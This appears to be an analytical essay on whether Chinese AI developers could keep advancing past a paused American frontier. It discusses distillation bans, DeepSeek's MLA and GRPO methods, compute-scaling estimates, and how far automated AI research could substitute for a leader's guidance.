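Comparing Chinese companies could help separate the two causes. Moonshot rents most of its training compute and prefers overseas providers, so the chip rule should affect it severely. DeepSeek should be affected less because it is moving to Huawei's chips, but it is reportedly struggling because American companies hide their models' reasoning. If DeepSeek's models fall behind as much as Moonshot's over the next year, distillation is the more likely cause, and if only Moonshot's do, chips are. The comparison would be imperfect because switching to Huawei's chips could itself cause delays.

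In July, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. Hindustan Times reports that he acknowledged that giving up distillation was causing ByteDance to fall behind. ByteDance was a strong developer, with the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena in March, and it still lost ground without the outputs of American models. Nobody has published how much ground it lost, and its large profits from other products may make catching up less urgent.

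### How often leaders overtake one another

The leading companies often overtake one another. By Epoch AI's count, the lead on the ECI changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. American companies built all the leading models.

Three American companies traded the lead in 2025. Google took it in March with Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI in April with o3, xAI in July with Grok 4, OpenAI again in August with GPT-5, and Google again in November with Gemini 3 Pro. Some of these changes may be measurement errors. Grok 4 scored only 0.7 points above o3, well within the uncertainty of either score. In December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored two points below Gemini 3 Pro, but their uncertainty intervals overlap so much that GPT-5.2 may have been the better model.

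This turnover is evidence that progress needn't be slow when there is no one further ahead to learn from, since the frontier has risen by 14 points a year. But from o3 to Gemini 3 Pro, each new leader beat the previous record by less than 4 points, which is about three and a half months of progress. To get a year ahead of a stopped frontier, a follower would have to make about four such advances in a row, with no American rival making any of them.

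The American companies also had far more compute than their Chinese competitors. Epoch AI's estimates imply that training GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute as training Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released three months later. The American companies had close rivals too, so each time one fell behind, it could study a better model within weeks, and it knew that its competitors were doing the same.

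Chinese companies that passed a paused frontier would have close rivals too. When DeepSeek released V4, CFR noted that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 performed comparably on most public benchmarks, and that the gap within China was much narrower than the gap with the United States. Most of China's leading developers also publish the weights of their best models, so a competitor can learn more from them than from a closed American model. Together, they would probably advance beyond parity faster than any one of them could alone, but they would have much less compute than the American companies had when they were overtaking one another.

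## Whether a follower at parity could find its own direction

A follower that has passed a stopped leader must decide for itself what to try next. Nobody has measured how well any follower would do this. People who build AI models have opinions about it, and most have a stake in the answer. Some early figures also exist on AI systems that do part of the research themselves.

### What Chinese developers say

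ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates a discussion of this question by several leading Chinese researchers at a summit in Beijing in January 2026. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, said that pretraining is very hard, but that Chinese teams are confident they can work it out within months because others have shown it can be done. He said that people don't know how to achieve long-term memory or continual learning (a model's ability to go on learning after its release), or whether they are possible. He added that people in China still prefer safer problems.

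Yao nevertheless thought it quite likely that a Chinese company would lead the world in three to five years. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance at 20% and called even that very optimistic. He said American companies devoted a huge amount of compute to next-generation research, while Alibaba's team used most of its compute just to meet delivery commitments.

Both men were talking about overtaking leaders who are still advancing. A paused leader would be much easier to pass, so Lin's 20% figure doesn't apply. His reason for caution still applies unless Chinese companies shift compute from customers to research. Both men also had something to gain from stressing both the promise of Chinese AI and its shortages, and the moderator ended the panel by calling for more capital and compute for Chinese AI.

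ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, expressed a similar worry when he ruled out distillation in July. According to AI Under Heaven, the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation only reproduces what Claude can already do, and that it could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly take ByteDance past the leader. ByteDance had already barred GPT's outputs from its training data in 2023, according to Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*, which summarises a Chinese report based on anonymous insiders. ByteDance's researchers may still distil the company's own models.

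From 2025 they asked for an exception at least three times, most recently after Moonshot released Kimi K3. They argued that a stronger model's outputs would show them which approaches already worked, so they wouldn't have to use scarce compute trying them all. A follower loses this help when it reaches parity. Zhang refused, even for models whose weights anyone can download.

ByteDance's record under this policy is mixed. It had more money and compute than Moonshot but no language model of K3's standing. Its video generator, Seedance 2.0, does compete at the global frontier, even though ByteDance reportedly trained it on weaker chips made to comply with American export rules. ByteDance also built the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena in March, and did so without distilling if staff obeyed the ban. But it could still see what American products did, so its record shows how a follower fares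 without distillation, not how it would fare without a leader.

Zhang's claim is too strong if he meant that a model trained on another's outputs can't surpass it, because a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs slightly surpassed it after reinforcement learning. He may have meant that a company that always copies never learns to explore. His motives are also in dispute. The Information reported that ByteDance partly wanted to avoid trouble with Washington because of TikTok, but Pekingnology's source says that TikTok was barely a factor. Zhang also had a reason to tell his staff that their rivals' method leads nowhere, because he was asking them to accept falling behind.

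Those who think distillation is oversold reply that it only gives a new model its start, and that a company has to build its own practice tasks, graders and training software in any case. The company can even replace that start by sampling many of its own model's attempts and training on the best, though this takes more compute. Some people who argue this distil models themselves, so they know the work well but have a reason to play down distillation's importance. If this view is right, a follower at parity already has most of the equipment it needs, but it would still have to choose which new abilities to train.

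### Originality and the "intelligence ceiling"

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, raised this problem in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, half a year before R1 was released. He said that people often put Chinese AI one or two years behind, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. He added that China would always be a follower unless that changed.

He estimated that the best Chinese methods needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, with a factor of two coming from model design and training and another factor of two from data. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a fourfold disadvantage is about nine months of progress. After a stop, a follower could close that gap by learning existing methods, but going further would require new ones.

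Liang thought that Chinese companies had enough money to innovate but lacked confidence and experience in organising talented people. He also said that innovation is expensive and inefficient, and that OpenAI had burned a lot of money to get where it was (CGTN, 2025). His company recruits people who want to do original work, so this warning also promoted the company to potential recruits.

An anonymous source told AI Under Heaven that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. DeepSeek had been looking for a field where it could have an impact, and had considered nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. This is one person's guess, but it suggests that a leader can influence a follower's choice of field as well as its methods.

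Tang Jie of Z.ai was confident about matching Anthropic's Fable but is more cautious about what comes after. AI Under Heaven reports his view that Chinese breakthroughs have made models more efficient without developing the principles behind them, and that China must now work on the "intelligence ceiling". At the January summit he distinguished scaling the known, by adding data and compute, from scaling the unknown, which means finding new paradigms. In a memo to staff, reported in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*, he put research on artificial general intelligence ahead of short-term sales, which requires patience from investors because Z.ai is a listed company.

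In an interview translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo agreed that R1 wasn't an original breakthrough "from 0 to 1", but argued that development "from 1 to 100" may have more impact. A follower that wants to go well past a paused frontier may need both breakthroughs and development, even if development matters more for AI's effects on the economy.

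Hardly anyone has estimated the size of the slowdown. One participant in an online discussion guessed that China would progress at most half as fast, and probably slower, if it had to push the frontier without American secrets. Neither this guess nor the comparison with a water-skier is based on a calculation.

All these warnings describe how companies behave while there is someone to copy. AI Under Heaven explains that Chinese companies imitate because it is the quickest way to get ahead of local rivals, and because it is safer to let someone else take the risk when money and compute are short. If the leaders stopped, companies that had caught up could no longer get ahead of their rivals by copying the leaders, so they would have more reason to take risks. Habits and organisations would take longer to change, so a follower might progress most slowly in its first year in front.

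### What followers have already invented

DeepSeek has produced at least two methods that other developers value. One is multi-head latent attention (MLA). A language model keeps a record of the earlier text and consults it for each new token, and this record takes a lot of memory when the text is long. MLA compresses the record to 5 to 13% of the memory that the common design needs. Liang said that a young researcher had the idea after reviewing how such designs had evolved, and that a team then needed months to make it work.

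The other is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method behind R1. Earlier methods often trained a second model to estimate how well each attempt should do, an expense that GRPO avoids by using the group's own scores:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

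Citing the company's own figures, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said at the January summit that it had doubled the efficiency with which its models learn from text by using an optimiser called Muon, and that a new attention design ran six to ten times as fast.

AI Under Heaven objects that such inventions mostly help Chinese companies build products that imitate American ones. But greater efficiency also lets a developer build more capable models with the chips it has. Estimates used in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) imply that doubling either training compute or the efficiency of methods adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score, equivalent to nearly four months of progress at the frontier. A follower that doubled the efficiency of its methods twice a year would gain about 9 points a year without inventing a new kind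 of model.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI praises DeepSeek's research taste, but doubts that companies with little compute can out-innovate the compute-rich companies that developed the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. He points out that checking whether an idea still works at large scale takes compute, and that some ideas, including the transformer, save more compute on larger runs.

Ho concedes that the inventions themselves may not have needed much compute. Google's researchers trained the largest model in the original transformer paper for three and a half days on eight chips, which is far less compute than any leading Chinese company has today. But Google could pursue many other ideas at the same time, most of which are now forgotten.

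His conclusion also concerns a race in which richer rivals keep advancing, so a compute-poor company has to out-innovate them. If those rivals have stopped, any innovation takes it further past them. The record Ho describes is therefore a reason to expect slow progress rather than none.

### Directions that need no leader

A follower can always train a larger model. Cunningham and colleagues take the ECI to rise by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute multiplied by efficiency. Yearly progress is then

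6.5 × ln(growth in compute × growth in efficiency)

The table applies this to a follower with nobody ahead of it. A threefold yearly improvement in methods is one published estimate for pretraining, and 4.5-fold is close to the yearly growth in training compute since 2010.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Points a year with no better methods | With methods improving 1.5-fold | With methods improving threefold |
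|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| 2-fold | 4.5 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 3-fold | 7.1 | 9.8 | 14.3 |
| 4.5-fold | 9.8 | 12.4 | 16.9 |

The bottom right figure is somewhat above the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured at the frontier, so the others may be a little high too. Even so, a follower that doubled its training compute every year and discovered nothing would gain about a third of what the frontier used to gain. This is the best reason to think progress would continue. But the follower would have to keep getting more chips, and a much larger run can disappoint, as GPT-4.5 did. The formula also assumes that the follower can find enough good data.

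Customers can supply a direction too. Tang told the summit that after Z.ai released GLM-4.5, users complained that it couldn't program a working version of the game Plants vs. Zombies. His team found that real programming environments contain many problems that the model's training had missed. The team collected many of these environments, trained the model in them with reinforcement learning, and reported much better results. Yao similarly described work on business products as larger pretraining and patient training on real tasks, with little radical innovation.

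Demand of this kind would continue after a stop, though it is weaker in China, where Yao says companies are less willing to pay for software. Benchmarks are a less reliable guide because they measure whether a model has improved but don't show a developer what to try next. Yao complained that Chinese companies give rankings too much weight, and praised DeepSeek for caring more about what the right thing to do is.

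Chinese companies could also learn from one another, and ByteDance's researchers already wanted to distil K3 as others had distilled Claude. The leading company would gain less, though it could still pick up ideas that its rivals had tried first. The benefit would be smaller if they all worked on the same safe problems.

### Automated research as a substitute for guidance

A follower at parity also has models about as good as those the leader had when it paused. If the follower's models are equally good at AI research, it can use them to look for its next improvements.

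In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning was a small part of the agents' work. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more compute, so it isn't clear how much the agents contributed.

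Cunningham and colleagues collect other figures. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and the company's report on Mythos Preview gave a self-reported productivity gain of about fourfold. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and companies that sell coding agents benefit from reporting large figures.

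People still choose the research questions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated researcher that could choose its own, by March 2028. This difference matters for a follower at parity because it lacks the leader's guidance most when choosing questions.

But cheap labour can make up for some missing guidance. In the earlier example, a team gave up on each doubtful approach after three failures, and so missed 22% of those that would have worked. If automation cut the cost of an attempt to a quarter, the team should give up only after six failures, and would miss 5%. Its persistence would be closer to that of a team that knows an approach works, but it would still waste effort on approaches that don't.

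This assumes that AI agents make the whole attempt cheaper. If compute for the experiment is half the cost, free labour can only halve the total. The team should then stop after four failures, and would miss 13%. Automation therefore helps most with ideas that researchers can test cheaply.

### Why the feedback is not yet self-sustaining

Better models could help a follower build still better ones, and so on. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would accelerate progress without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities: the efficiency gained from extra research effort, the research effort gained from more capable models, and the capability gained from better efficiency. Progress accelerates if the product is greater than one.

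They set the first at 1, because they estimate that research effort and the efficiency of methods have both roughly tripled each year. The third is the 6.5 used above. For the product to reach 1, each additional ECI point must make AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, though it seems to be rising. That makes the product about 0.6.

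Feedback of that strength would still help a follower. Suppose its staff and chips stay fixed, and twice the research effort brings discoveries twice as fast. In this model, if AI gave no help, the pace of improvement would halve each time efficiency doubled, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. With feedback at today's estimated strength, the pace would fall by only a quarter with each doubling. After about three doublings, which is a year's progress at the old frontier, the follower would be moving at about 40% of its initial pace, compared with 12% without AI's help.

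The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. But if part of that tenfold gain comes from companies copying one another, a follower with nobody ahead to copy would gain less.

The loop can also run into bottlenecks. The paper mentions experimental compute, data and the human judgement that researchers call taste. It also considers AI that improves only one part of the training process. If two parts each account for half the cost, making one of them ten times as efficient reduces the total by 45%, and making it free would save only half. AI probably helps more with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, than with designing new architectures. A follower might then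 make rapid gains in efficiency, where Chinese companies are already strong, but still have as much trouble finding new ideas as before.

### A follower short of compute

A follower with the leader's tools may not have enough chips to run them. By Parrack's rough estimate, a leader with 3.5 times the follower's compute would still do research 1.9 times as fast. More compute lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but some work has to wait for earlier results, so research speed rises by less than compute does.

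The next table extends the square-root relation implied by Parrack's estimate to larger compute ratios, which the estimate does not cover. These ratios come from the section on the measured gap.

| Leader's compute relative to the follower's | Follower's speed relative to the leader's old speed | Time to make a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 53% | 1.9 years |
| 9 times | 32% | 3.1 years |
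| 16 times | 24% | 4.1 years |

The follower's position would improve if it kept adding chips while the leader was paused. If its compute doubled each year and it reached parity after ten months, a 3.5-fold disadvantage would have shrunk to about twofold by then, and the follower would start at about 71% of the leader's old speed. Holding that speed would be harder, because the leader's pace relied on compute that grew every year. The AI Futures Project expects the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to still be behind in 2027 and 2028, which the project considers the crucial years for automated research.

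Parrack argues that a compute advantage speeds up research more as AI improves, because chips then run AI researchers as well as experiments. Ho likewise thinks that automated research could widen the gap between companies with a lot of compute and those with little. If research speed became proportional to compute, a follower with a 3.5-fold compute disadvantage would do research at 29% of the speed the leader would have had with the same models. But automation could make both speeds much higher than those of 2026.

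How the follower reached parity might also matter. Researchers at Chinese laboratories told The Economist (in the article republished by Hindustan Times) that recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors, may depend on sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have. AI Under Heaven suggests instead that if a Chinese company could distil a model capable of improving itself, Beijing would never need to copy America again. The researchers' view seems more convincing for now, because OpenAI's agents spend much of their time on code, evaluations and research infrastructure that the company has built over years.

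How much a follower would miss the leaders' guidance therefore also depends on when the leaders stop. If they had stopped in late 2026, a follower at parity would have had something like OpenAI's intern, and its own people would still have had to choose the questions. If they stop only after building a system that can choose good questions itself, a follower that matches them will have that ability too, and its shortage of chips will hold it back more than having no one to follow.
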